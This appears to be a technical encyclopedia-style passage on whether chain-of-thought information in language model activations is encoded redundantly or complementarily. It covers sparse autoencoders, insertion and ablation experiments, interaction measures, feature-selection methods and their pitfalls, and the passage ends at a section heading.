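# Redundant and complementary encoding of reasoning steps in language model activations

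## What redundant and complementary encoding mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets the model to write intermediate reasoning before its answer. The prompt can include an instruction such as "think step by step" or a few worked examples. CoT prompting often raises accuracy on problems that take several steps, and it also changes the numbers the model computes internally. Redundant and complementary encoding are two accounts of how those numbers carry the useful information. If the encoding is redundant, many internal components hold overlapping versions of the information, and any few of them are enough. If it is complementary, each component supplies something the others lack.

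Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give a simple example of CoT in which a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. Under a CoT prompt, it typically writes down Pythagoras's theorem, works out 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to reach 30. In a direct-answer run, where the model gets the same question without CoT prompting, it has to produce "30" without writing any of those steps. It might compute the 13 internally, it might have memorised this very common triangle, or both might happen at once in different parts of the network.

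### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Today's language models are mostly transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the token and its position. Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in. Within a layer, attention heads fetch information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron transforms the information at a single position. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes the vector after the last layer as a plain sum:

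h = x + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

Here x is the embedding and each Δ is one layer's contribution. The model then converts h into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes.

An activation is the vector of numbers that a language model computes at a given layer and token position. In Pythia-2.8B, a small open model from the research group EleutherAI, the residual stream has 2,560 numbers per token and passes through 32 layers.

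Layers add to the residual stream, so information can persist from one layer to the next, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains for transformers in general. This design allows both redundant encoding, in which two layers each write a version of the same fact, and complementary encoding, in which they write different facts that a later layer combines. The architecture alone does not determine which of these a trained model does.

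### Sparse autoencoders and features

To ask how many places hold a piece of information, researchers need a way of counting places. Single entries of an activation serve badly, because a model can represent more concepts than it has entries, so that one entry takes part in many concepts. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of a model whose own weights stay fixed. In the standard form that *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives, it has an encoder and a decoder:

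f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths f, usually much longer than x. The function σ typically sets negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation as x̂, a weighted sum of the columns of D plus a constant. Each column is a feature, a direction in activation space. The strength fᵢ measures how much of feature i the activation contains.

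Training minimises a loss with two terms, in the simplest version:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The reconstruction loss on the left penalises any difference between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The sparsity penalty on the right grows with the total strength of the features, and λ sets its weight. Together they train the SAE to describe each activation with a few features from a large dictionary. For example, the GPT-2 SAEs in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) have about 32,000 features for activations of 768 numbers. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) lists some variants that drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

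The rebuilt copy is never exact. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a normalised reconstruction error of 0.21 for an off-the-shelf SAE on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, so the SAE's features miss some of what the model computes. The dictionary is also not unique. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that separately trained SAEs can differ in their individual features while matching in the broader subspaces those features occupy. If one SAE splits a direction into two nearly parallel features and another keeps it whole, an experimenter will find a redundant pair in the first dictionary and a single feature in the second, even though the model is the same.

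### Inserting and removing features

Looking at which features are active shows only that they accompany CoT prompting. To find out whether they do anything, researchers intervene on them.

Insertion copies feature values from one run into another. It is a form of activation patching, the general technique of overwriting some of a model's activations with activations saved from another run. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) ran a model on grade-school word problems, both with and without a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt. They encoded an activation from each run as features, then replaced the strengths of a chosen set S in the direct-answer run with those from the CoT run. They left all other features at their direct-answer values, decoded the mixture back into an activation, and ran the model's remaining layers on it. They measured the change in the log-probability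 of the correct answer.

Removal, also called ablation, deletes or suppresses features in a run. A common recipe subtracts each chosen feature's contribution from the original activation:

x′ = x − Σ fᵢdᵢ, summed over the features in S

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Subtracting from x, and not from the rebuilt x̂, leaves untouched whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two patching experiments in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Inserting activations from a run that shows a behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Removing them from the run that shows the behaviour tests whether the model needs them to maintain it. They warn that neither result implies the other.

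### Three cases for a pair of features

The difference between the two tests becomes exact with a value function. Let v(S) be the gain in the log-probability of the correct answer when the features in S are present, compared with having none of them:

v(S) = log P(answer with S present) − log P(answer with none present)

A feature is "present" when it takes its value from the CoT run and "absent" when it takes its value from the direct-answer run. By definition, v(none) = 0. With natural logarithms, a gain of 2 multiplies the answer's probability by about 7.4, for example from 5% to 37%.

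Suppose two features, A and B, together give a gain of 2, so that v(AB) = 2. This doesn't determine the gain from each alone. In the triangle problem, A and B might both supply the hypotenuse, so that either is enough. They might supply separate pieces of evidence for "30", each adding a gain of 1. Or A might supply the hypotenuse and B the sum of the legs, and a later layer can't use either one without the other.

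| Case | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Inserting one feature alone | Removing one from the pair | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 2 | 2 | 2 | gain of 2 | no loss | −2 |
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 2 | gain of 1 | loss of 1 | 0 |
| Synergistic | 0 | 0 | 2 | no gain | loss of 2 | +2 |

The interaction in the last column is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects:

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

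The interaction is negative for redundant features, zero for additive ones and positive for synergistic ones. Additive and synergistic features both count as complementary, since each feature supplies something the other does not. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) applies the same difference to the camera images, joint positions and instructions that a robot-control model receives. Kim and Park caution that a negative value can reflect either redundancy or suppression, where one input interferes with another. The same is true of features. If v(A) = 2, v(B) = 1 and v(AB) = 0.5, the interaction is strongly negative, but A and B need not share any information.

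Rearranging the terms brings out why one kind of experiment is never enough:

interaction = [v(AB) − v(B)] − [v(A) − v(none)]

The left bracket is the loss from removing A from the pair, and the right bracket is the gain from inserting A alone, so the interaction is the difference between the two. In the redundant case, removing either feature alone causes no loss. A researcher who only runs removal experiments, one feature at a time, will conclude that A and B do not matter, although either one alone produces the full gain. In the synergistic case, inserting either feature alone has no effect, so a researcher who only inserts single features will miss two features that the model needs.

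Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem with logic gates. If a component C works when either A or B is intact, breaking only one of them changes nothing, and if C needs both, restoring only one changes nothing. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add an additive gate and prove that, in simple circuits, removal fully recovers AND and additive gates but not OR gates, while insertion fully recovers OR and additive gates but not AND gates. They also note that most methods for finding circuits in language models rely on removal, which would make those methods least reliable where a model encodes the same information redundantly.

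Removing features jointly can reveal redundancy that removing them one at a time misses. Hu and colleagues cite an example from neuroscience. When experimenters silenced a motor-planning area in one hemisphere of mouse brains, the activity that predicts the animal's next movement soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both hemispheres, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Silencing only one side at a time would have suggested that neither was essential. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small language model. Ablating a single unit changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of natural log-probability), while ablating a block of units worsened them by more than the sum of the single-unit effects. The paper attributes the small single-unit effects to redundancy rather than irrelevance.

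Small losses do not always mean redundancy, though. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names, using sentences where the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Ablating one such feature lowered the model's preference for the right name by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts with that name, and ablating fifteen together still left the model correct on 98% of prompts. The paper attributes this to redundant pathways. But each feature had almost no effect on prompts with other names, so ablating fifteen may remove only one or two that matter on any given prompt. If the model's preference for the right name was large enough to begin with, it would still answer correctly without redundant pathways.

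Features of a real model seldom fall neatly into one row of the table, and one feature can stand in different relations to different partners. In Llama-3.2-1B, *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) describes an early feature that responds to tokens beginning with "J". With a later feature that helps the model handle names it has a positive interaction. With another early feature, specific to "Jacob", its interaction is about −0.375, plausibly because both register the same token. (These features come from a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder.)

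A pair of features can appear to have no effect because of a third feature that nobody tested. Suppose that A, B and C are three copies, any one of which gives the full gain of 2. With C present, the interaction of A and B is 2 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 0, and removing both leaves the gain unchanged. Kim and Park therefore average the interaction over many backgrounds of other inputs. However, averaging can also hide interactions. Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features, are 1 for both A and B in all three rows of the table.

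Whether two features look redundant or complementary also depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose a pair is additive in log-probability and the right answer starts at a probability of 5%. Each feature alone raises the probability to about 14%, and the two together raise it to 37%, which is 15 percentage points more than the separate gains add up to. The same pair is therefore synergistic in probability. Log-probability gains are also limited because no probability can exceed 1. A model that already gives the right answer a probability of 50% can gain at most 0.69 in log-probability, so two features that carry quite different information may look redundant because either one alone produces most of the possible gain.

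### Readable information and used information

Everything so far concerns how features affect the answer. Much of the literature instead covers what an observer can read from them, and then conflates the two questions.

Researchers usually read information from activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from them. If a probe recovers the hypotenuse from feature A and also from feature B, the information is redundantly readable. Partial information decomposition formalizes this idea by splitting the information that several variables jointly provide about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. The model may still use only one of the features. If later layers use A but not B, then v(A) = 2, v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 2, so the interaction is zero even though the two features hold identical information. Features with different contents can also have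 a negative interaction. For example, A might carry the computed hypotenuse and B a memory that the 5-12-13 triangle has a perimeter of 30. If either is enough for the answer, their interaction is −2.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) states the general principle that probes measure whether information is available, not whether the model uses it. Tiwari and colleagues measured this difference in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They took an existing probe that detects truthfulness, ranked SAE features by their alignment with it, and ranked the same features by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Ablating 16 to 54 features from the overlap flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. When they chose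 the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so the probe's features had some effect on the answer but were a poor guide to what drove it. The model was answering factual statements under an instruction to deceive, and the task involved no reasoning text.

In CoT, it can be unclear what a successful probe has read. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on activations from just before a model's written reasoning first named a wrong candidate, and before it had named the right one. With Qwen3.5-4B on a synthetic puzzle, the probes identified the candidate about to appear 97% of the time, against a chance level of 23%. They identified the final answer 22% of the time, barely above the 19% expected from guessing. A probe that seems to find the answer in many places may therefore be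 detecting the next word instead. With a different model, task and probe, however, the final answer was easier to read than the upcoming candidate.

An experiment in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) suggests that we can't infer how a model uses information from how that information is arranged in its training data. The experiment added invented words to the training data of models that sort utterances by intent. One pair of words was interchangeable, and another pair determined the intent only when both appeared. The trained models' outputs showed the expected redundant interaction in every test item with the interchangeable pair, but the expected synergy in only 3% to 6% of items with the other pair. The experiment studied input words rather than internal features, and rounding the outputs may have hidden some of the synergy. Still, the models apparently had not learned to use the words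 in the way the data combined them.

### Why "distributed" settles neither question

Papers on CoT often report that the useful information is "distributed". Chen and colleagues concluded this in their study of Pythia models because randomly chosen CoT features often raised the log-probability of the right answer more than the same number of features picked for the largest change between runs. This is good evidence that the effect does not come from a few standout features alone, but it is much weaker evidence about how the many features relate to one another.

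Suppose a hundred features together produce a gain of 2. They could be a hundred copies, each sufficient for the full gain, a hundred separate contributions of 0.02, or parts of a single condition that produces no gain until all hundred are present. Inserting ten of them at random yields a gain of 2, 0.2 or 0 respectively, and removing ten from the full set reduces the gain by 0, 0.2 or 2. The word "distributed" fits all three cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't specify which features information can be read from. Hu and colleagues mention that experimenters could decode task variables from the activity of prefrontal neurons even after excluding the cells that individually responded to those variables. The code is therefore distributed in the sense of where the variables can be read, but this result alone doesn't show which cells the rest of the brain uses.

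### What depends on the answer

The distinction between redundant and complementary encoding matters partly because written reasoning may not reflect the computation behind an answer. Barez and colleagues classified 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning and estimated that 21.7% of them base their methods or safety arguments on the assumption that it does. They doubt the assumption, partly because a transformer can follow several routes to an answer at once while its text presents only one. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, makes the same argument. The omission matters less if the routes are redundant, because the written route may be enough to produce the answer on its own. If they are complementary, the text leaves out something that the answer needed.

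The same ambiguity affects tests that edit the text. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after experimenters deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning. They take this as a sign that the step had little causal effect. But deleting a step can give the same result whether the model never used the step or used it but had another way to reach the answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws the corresponding distinction for features. Inserting CoT features shows that they can steer a direct answer, but showing that the answer depends on them requires removing them.

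Developers would like to control a model by monitoring or editing a few features instead of the whole network. If those features are redundant copies, monitoring one may be enough to detect the information, but deleting one won't change the model's behaviour. If they are synergistic, deleting any one stops the behaviour, but monitoring only one will raise false alarms whenever it is active without the others.

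## Selecting features that respond to reasoning text

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers need a shortlist before they can insert or remove any. Most studies of reasoning score each feature separately by how much more strongly it responds to reasoning text than to other text, and keep the highest scorers. This is quick and requires no intervention on the model. But the scores don't measure how the chosen features relate to one another, and a feature can score highly just by responding to words that people and models usually use when they write out their reasoning.

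### Scoring features one at a time

The simplest score is the difference in a feature's average strength between two sets of texts. Chen and colleagues ranked features by how much their strength changed between the CoT and direct-answer runs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, contrasted two versions of the same solution. For each of 100 maths problems, GPT-4.1 wrote a verbal version that describes the steps and a symbolic version that shows the calculations. Li and colleagues averaged each feature's strength over the tokens of each version, took the absolute difference, and averaged that over the problems. Features for commas and sentence breaks largely cancel out because both versions contain them. A feature that is equally strong in both versions would also cancel out, even if it is important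 to the solution.

They then amplified one highly ranked feature while the model solved new problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose from 60.33% to 62.67% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 82.67% to 85.67% in a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The gains were 7 and 9 problems out of 300, and Li and colleagues searched for good features and amplification strengths on the same 300 problems. On harder problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B did no better and Gemma-2-9B did slightly worse.

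Raw differences favour features whose strengths are large to begin with. Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing by the spread:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

A feature that averages 3 on reasoning text and 1 on other text, with a standard deviation of 2 on both, has a Cohen's d of 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

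Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from vocabulary. They compared DeepSeek-R1's solutions with reference solutions to the same problems, looked for words that R1 used much more often, and settled on ten that indicate reasoning, of the same kind as "wait" and "maybe". Their ReasonScore for feature i is

ReasonScoreᵢ = pᵢ(near) · Hᵢ^α − pᵢ(elsewhere)

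The term pᵢ(near) is the feature's share of the average strength of all features in a window from two tokens before these words to three tokens after. The term pᵢ(elsewhere) is its share in the rest of the text. Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one to 1 if it responds equally to all of them. The exponent α, set to 0.7, controls how strongly Hᵢ reduces the first term. For example, a feature that responds equally to two of the ten words has an Hᵢ of log 2 / log 10, or about 0.30, which cuts its first term to 43% of its value.

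They applied the score to an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on layer 19 of the same kind of R1-trained Llama, and took the 200 highest-scoring features. After inspecting the texts that activated each one, they kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then amplified each of the 46 alone on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Nine raised accuracy by at least 0.5 percentage points, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points.

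The study's two headline results, both on MATH-500, come from different features. Feature 4395 raised accuracy by 2.2 points, from 93.2% to 95.4%. Feature 16778 lengthened the average reasoning by 20.5%, from 3,900 to 4,700 tokens, but raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. The largest accuracy gain on any benchmark came from feature 61104, which raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 53.3% to 66.7% while making the reasoning slightly shorter. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so this gain amounts to four more correct answers. Feature 4395's gain on MATH-500 amounts to 11, and Galichin and colleagues had used MATH-500 to pick the features they tested further.

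These results suggest that single features can influence how a model reasons. Several features each added 1 to 2 points on MATH-500, but Galichin and colleagues amplified them one at a time, so the results don't show whether the gains overlap or add up.

### Duplicates on the shortlist and features missing from it

Neither Cohen's d nor ReasonScore lowers a feature's score for resembling one already on the list, so a shortlist of 100 features could in principle contain the same signal 100 times. If any small subset of such a list turns out to be sufficient, the redundancy may come from the selection and be weak evidence of how the model encodes reasoning in general. Duplicates might also help explain why Chen and colleagues' randomly chosen features often outperformed their top-ranked ones.

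Individual scores can also miss features that are informative only in combination. Suppose feature P responds to arithmetic and sentence length, while feature Q responds only to sentence length. Arithmetic adds 1 to P's strength in CoT text and nothing in direct answers. Sentence length adds the same amount to P and Q, with a standard deviation of 3 in both kinds of text. If average sentence length is the same in both, P has a d of only 0.33 and Q has a d of 0, which puts Q near the bottom of the ranking. But subtracting Q from P removes the effect of sentence length, so P − Q separates the two kinds of text perfectly.

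Statisticians have studied both problems for a long time. *Minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance* selection (mRMR), a criterion from Peng and colleagues that *Large Language Model Pruning* (2024) describes in the context of shrinking networks, weighs a feature's information about the label against its overlap with other features. In its usual form, mRMR first picks the most informative feature. It then repeatedly adds the candidate i with the highest value of

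I(fᵢ; y) − (1/|S|) Σ I(fᵢ; fⱼ), summed over the features j already in S

Here y is the label, such as "CoT" or "direct answer", and I is mutual information, the number of bits of information one variable provides about another. In a small example, three features, A, B and C, are each either on or off, and half of the texts are CoT. B is an exact copy of A, while C is less accurate but its errors are independent of A's.

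| Feature | Matches the label | Bits about the label | Bits shared with A | Score once A is in S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | 0.50 | – | chosen first |
| B | 89% | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| C | 81% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Individual ranking selects A and B, which together still provide only 0.50 bits. mRMR selects A and C, which together provide 0.62.

However, mRMR would still miss feature Q from the earlier example. Its relevance term scores features individually, and Q alone carries no information about the label. mRMR also penalizes Q as redundant because it shares a sentence-length signal with P, even though that shared signal is what makes Q useful.

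Sparse probing can in principle handle both cases. Researchers look for the k features that best predict the label when a linear classifier uses them together. An exact copy adds almost nothing to such a classifier, so it is unlikely to be selected, while Q could be selected because the classifier can subtract it from P. The search is difficult because an SAE with 16,384 features has about 10¹⁹ possible sets of five. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched for sets of neurons in this way, using an exact optimisation method for small k. For larger k, it trained a classifier, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated the process with fewer neurons.

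Both methods begin by discarding neurons with small mean differences, to save computation. *ESSI* (2026), which applies the exact method to SAE features of images, keeps only the 50 features with the largest differences. This filter would remove Q before the search began. Some benchmarks simplify the procedure further, such as *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which ranks features individually by mean difference and trains a classifier on the top one or five. This has the same weaknesses as other individual rankings. A good classifier is also weak evidence that the SAE has learned anything meaningful. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that sparse-probing accuracy stayed high even when core parts of the SAE were frozen at random values, because almost any concept will match some of the SAE's tens of thousands of features by chance.

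No published study appears to have applied mRMR or k-sparse probing to the features that distinguish CoT from direct answers. A few related methods come close:

- *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) trains a small SAE on reasoning prompts and penalises correlations between its features. This discourages duplicates when the SAE learns its dictionary, but it is not a way of choosing among the features of an existing SAE.
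- Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested a selection method called SpARE that ranks features by their mutual information with the model's behaviour. That is the relevance half of mRMR without the redundancy half, and they did not test it on CoT.
- *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) compares features with "knockoffs", synthetic stand-ins that have similar correlations but no extra information about the label, in order to limit false discoveries. Knockoff tests normally ask what a feature adds to all the others, so two exact copies of an informative feature could both fail.
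- *MinShap* (2026) measures what a feature adds to a set of others, and assumes that a feature which adds nothing to a small set adds nothing to a larger one. Synergistic features violate this assumption, because each adds nothing until the other is present.

A method that removes duplicates to produce a short list of features may discard the evidence that a model encodes something redundantly. It may also discard features that are useful only as a pair.

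### Whether the selected features track reasoning

Even a shortlist without duplicates may consist of features that respond to wording rather than reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must respond much more strongly to text that involves reasoning than to text that doesn't. It must not respond to other text just because it contains typical reasoning phrases, such as "therefore". And it must still respond to the same reasoning in different words.

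The experiments covered 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, using six open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The reasoning text came either from worked solutions to hard maths problems or from general questions with written-out reasoning, and the comparison text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. All the text was split into chunks of 64 tokens, and each feature's maximum strength was recorded in each chunk. The 100 features with the highest Cohen's d were then selected for each combination. In the 14 main combinations, these features had an average d of 0.68 to 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text fairly well.

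Ma and colleagues then identified the tokens that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into the non-reasoning text. They tried single tokens, short phrases, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the selected features responded more strongly to the altered text. This range includes small effects, with a d as low as 0.2, and uses each feature's strongest response to any form of insertion. In the main combinations, 23% to 66% of features showed large effects, with a d of at least 0.8.

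In the main combinations, 364 of the 1,400 selected features did not respond to inserted tokens, and Ma and colleagues examined 248 of these using Gemini 3 Pro. For each feature, Gemini proposed a pattern it might detect and wrote two kinds of counterexample: non-reasoning text that contains the pattern, and paraphrases of reasoning that avoid it. Non-reasoning text counted if it activated the feature to more than half of its maximum on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if the feature stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to produce three valid counterexamples of each kind. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them as confounds with high confidence. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

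This is strong evidence that a high contrast score doesn't establish that a feature tracks reasoning, but weaker evidence that no features track reasoning. The conditions exclude a feature that responds both to "therefore" and to the inference that usually follows it. Ten rounds of adversarial search is also a demanding test, and it's unclear how many features for simpler concepts would pass it. Chunks of 64 tokens may be too short to contain a step that depends on a much earlier one. Maths solutions also differ from web text in subject as well as in reasoning. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) avoids this last problem by comparing high-reward and low-reward reasoning in the same format, although such a comparison can introduce the confound named in the title.

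The results are also relevant to ReasonScore. Among other models, Ma and colleagues tested the R1-trained Llama at layer 19, using Galichin and colleagues' SAE. Between 59% and 77% of the selected features responded to inserted tokens, and none of the 40 features they examined further passed. Ma and colleagues selected features by Cohen's d, so their list may not include many of Galichin and colleagues' 46. But ReasonScore is higher for features that are active around particular words, so the features it selects are obvious candidates for the same test.

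Ma and colleagues also amplified the top three features in one Gemma model, one at a time. Accuracy on AIME stayed at 26.7% with one feature and fell to 20% and 10% with the others, while accuracy on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) fell with all three. They don't treat these results as decisive, because amplifying a feature for a word like "wait" can change what a model writes even if the feature doesn't represent any reasoning. By the same argument, Galichin and colleagues' gains do not show that their features represent reasoning.

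### How a sparse dictionary can lose distributed content

Ma and colleagues say explicitly that their tests do not rule out reasoning information spread across many features. They also prove a theorem about why an SAE might favour cues over such information. It models an activation on reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and g is everything that varies between one piece of reasoning and another. The varied part is random and spreads evenly over n further directions, at right angles to the cue and to one another. Its average energy (squared length) is 1 before scaling by b.

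The theorem assumes a perfect dictionary W that contains all of these directions, so any loss comes from the pressure for sparsity. The feature strengths z minimise

‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

Because the directions are at right angles, the minimisation separates into one small problem per direction. The solution moves each strength towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that. The cue loses λ/2 once. The varied part loses up to λ/2 in every one of its n directions, and the more directions there are, the less it has in each. The theorem states that the recovered share of its energy is on average at most

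Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√n / (2b)

For example, if λ/b = 0.2, b = 1 and the cue has strength 1, every strength moves towards zero by 0.1.

| Directions n | Typical strength in each | u | Bound on the varied part | Exact share of the varied part | Share of the cue's energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 900 | 0.03 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 0.81 |

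With 900 directions, a typical strength is a third of the threshold, so the code keeps almost none of the varied part, although that part has the same total energy as the cue. Under the same model, the exact shares are even lower than the bound.

SAEs that keep only the K strongest features have a similar problem. Their recovered share is at most (K/n)(2 ln 2n + 2), where n is the number of directions. With K = 10, this limit is 19% for 900 directions and 5.5% for 3,600.

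The theorem shows that this loss is possible but doesn't establish that it occurs in trained models, and Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments. An even spread over all directions is close to the worst case for a sparse code. If each piece of reasoning used a few directions strongly, an SAE would keep most of it. A real SAE also learns its dictionary from data and may find directions that combine common patterns.

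Still, the theorem implies that reasoning content spread thinly over many directions may not appear in any SAE feature, and may end up in the reconstruction error instead. Galichin and colleagues' SAE reconstructs 84.2% of the variance in its model's activations, and some of the remaining 15.8% could be content that the model uses. A researcher who studies only the features might find a cue and several near-copies of it, and conclude that the encoding is redundant, even if the SAE missed the complementary part. Intervening on the features wouldn't reveal the mistake, because inserting them would not transfer the missing content and removing them would leave it in place.

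### Duplicates that come from the dictionary

The standard sparsity penalty does little to stop an SAE from learning duplicates, because the penalty is the same for one feature with a strength of 2 as for two parallel features with a strength of 1 each.

In *feature splitting*, one SAE has a single feature where another has several narrower ones. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) models this as a set of features that share one direction but are active on different inputs. Suppose a feature for arithmetic splits into four equal parts, for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. If CoT text raises all four equally, each part has only a quarter of the original difference in mean strength. A ranking could then drop all four in favour of an unsplit feature that contains less information.

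Liu and colleagues found signs of this problem when they steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B on tasks such as changing the sentiment of a text. Some low-ranked features pointed in nearly the same direction as a classifier trained on the task. In Gemma, the team also replaced the lower half of a top-100 list with 50 random features from ranks 51 to 150, and repeated this 32 times. Some of these lists outperformed the original, so the original was not the best available. But with 32 attempts, a few would probably do better by chance even if the ranking were sound.

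Their remedy is to add the closest neighbours of the top features, which is roughly the opposite of mRMR. The success rate rose in every comparison, but by very different amounts. When the task was to make text less toxic, one ranking method improved from 71.3% to 75.5% in Gemma, while another rose only from 73.77% to 73.79%. The two remedies are compatible because they serve different purposes. Adding neighbours helps push an activation in a certain direction by collecting all of that direction's fragments, while mRMR helps count separate pieces of information by counting the fragments once.

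*Absorption* can make one variable look like two complementary ones. It occurs when a general feature stops responding wherever a more specific feature is active, and the specific feature represents the general information as well as its own. For example, a feature for words that start with "s" may not respond to "short", because the feature for "short" already represents the first letter. Each feature then responds to inputs that the other misses, so a researcher might think they represent separate information, even if the model has one general variable for the first letter.

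Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that SAE features active on a large share of tokens tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions and together reconstruct a single axis. Feature strengths cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If CoT prompting raises that quantity, one feature becomes stronger and the other weaker. A ranking by absolute difference, like that of Li and colleagues, may select both.

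Suvorikova and colleagues measured how much separately trained dictionaries disagree by comparing SAEs that differed only in their random starting values, across four language models. They matched whole dictionaries and estimated what fraction of each feature corresponds to each feature in the other SAE, so a split appears as one feature divided among several. A claim that two features are redundant is therefore more convincing if it holds across several SAEs trained on the same activations.

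Whether two features count as duplicates depends on what a researcher compares. Suvorikova and colleagues distinguish the features' directions, the inputs on which they are active, and their effects on the output. They prove that two features can share a direction without ever being active together, and that features with unrelated directions can always be active together. None of these similarities guarantees a negative interaction. If the rest of the model were linear, removing two identical features would change the logits by exactly the sum of their separate effects. Identical features have redundant effects only when later computation saturates, so that a second copy adds less than the first.

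### Step-level autoencoders

Repetition in reasoning text is another source of overlap. If a model computes 13 in one step and uses it in the next three, features for 13 may be active in all four steps. An ordinary SAE encodes each token's activation separately, so its features mix what a step adds with what the model carries over from earlier steps.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, try to separate the two. A transformer encoder takes the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and compresses the current step into a sparse vector of features. A second transformer, the decoder, has to reproduce the text of the step from that vector and the earlier text, so the features don't need to repeat anything in the earlier text. A little added noise and a sparsity penalty, which training adjusts automatically to meet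 a target, limit how much the features can hold.

They trained one version from Qwen2.5-0.5B and another from Llama-3.2-1B, then trained classifiers to predict properties of each step from its features. On GSM8K, the classifiers predicted whether a step was correct with 79% and 81% accuracy, compared with 74% for the better of two ordinary SAE baselines and 70% for a naive baseline. On MATH-500, they reached 83% and 86%, slightly below the ordinary SAE's 87%. The step-level features were far better at predicting a step's first token and its length, with an average length error of about 2 on GSM8K compared with 26. But reproducing a step requires both, so this mostly confirms that training worked.

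Yang and colleagues also conclude that models have some information about whether a step is correct before they write it. The classifiers don't establish this, because the encoder takes the completed step as input. A more basic difference from an ordinary SAE is that the encoder and decoder start as copies of a language model and are then trained further. Their features therefore describe what the new encoder learned to extract from the text, which the original model may not compute. The method can reduce repetition between steps, but features within a step can still overlap.

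## Attributing the answer to individual features

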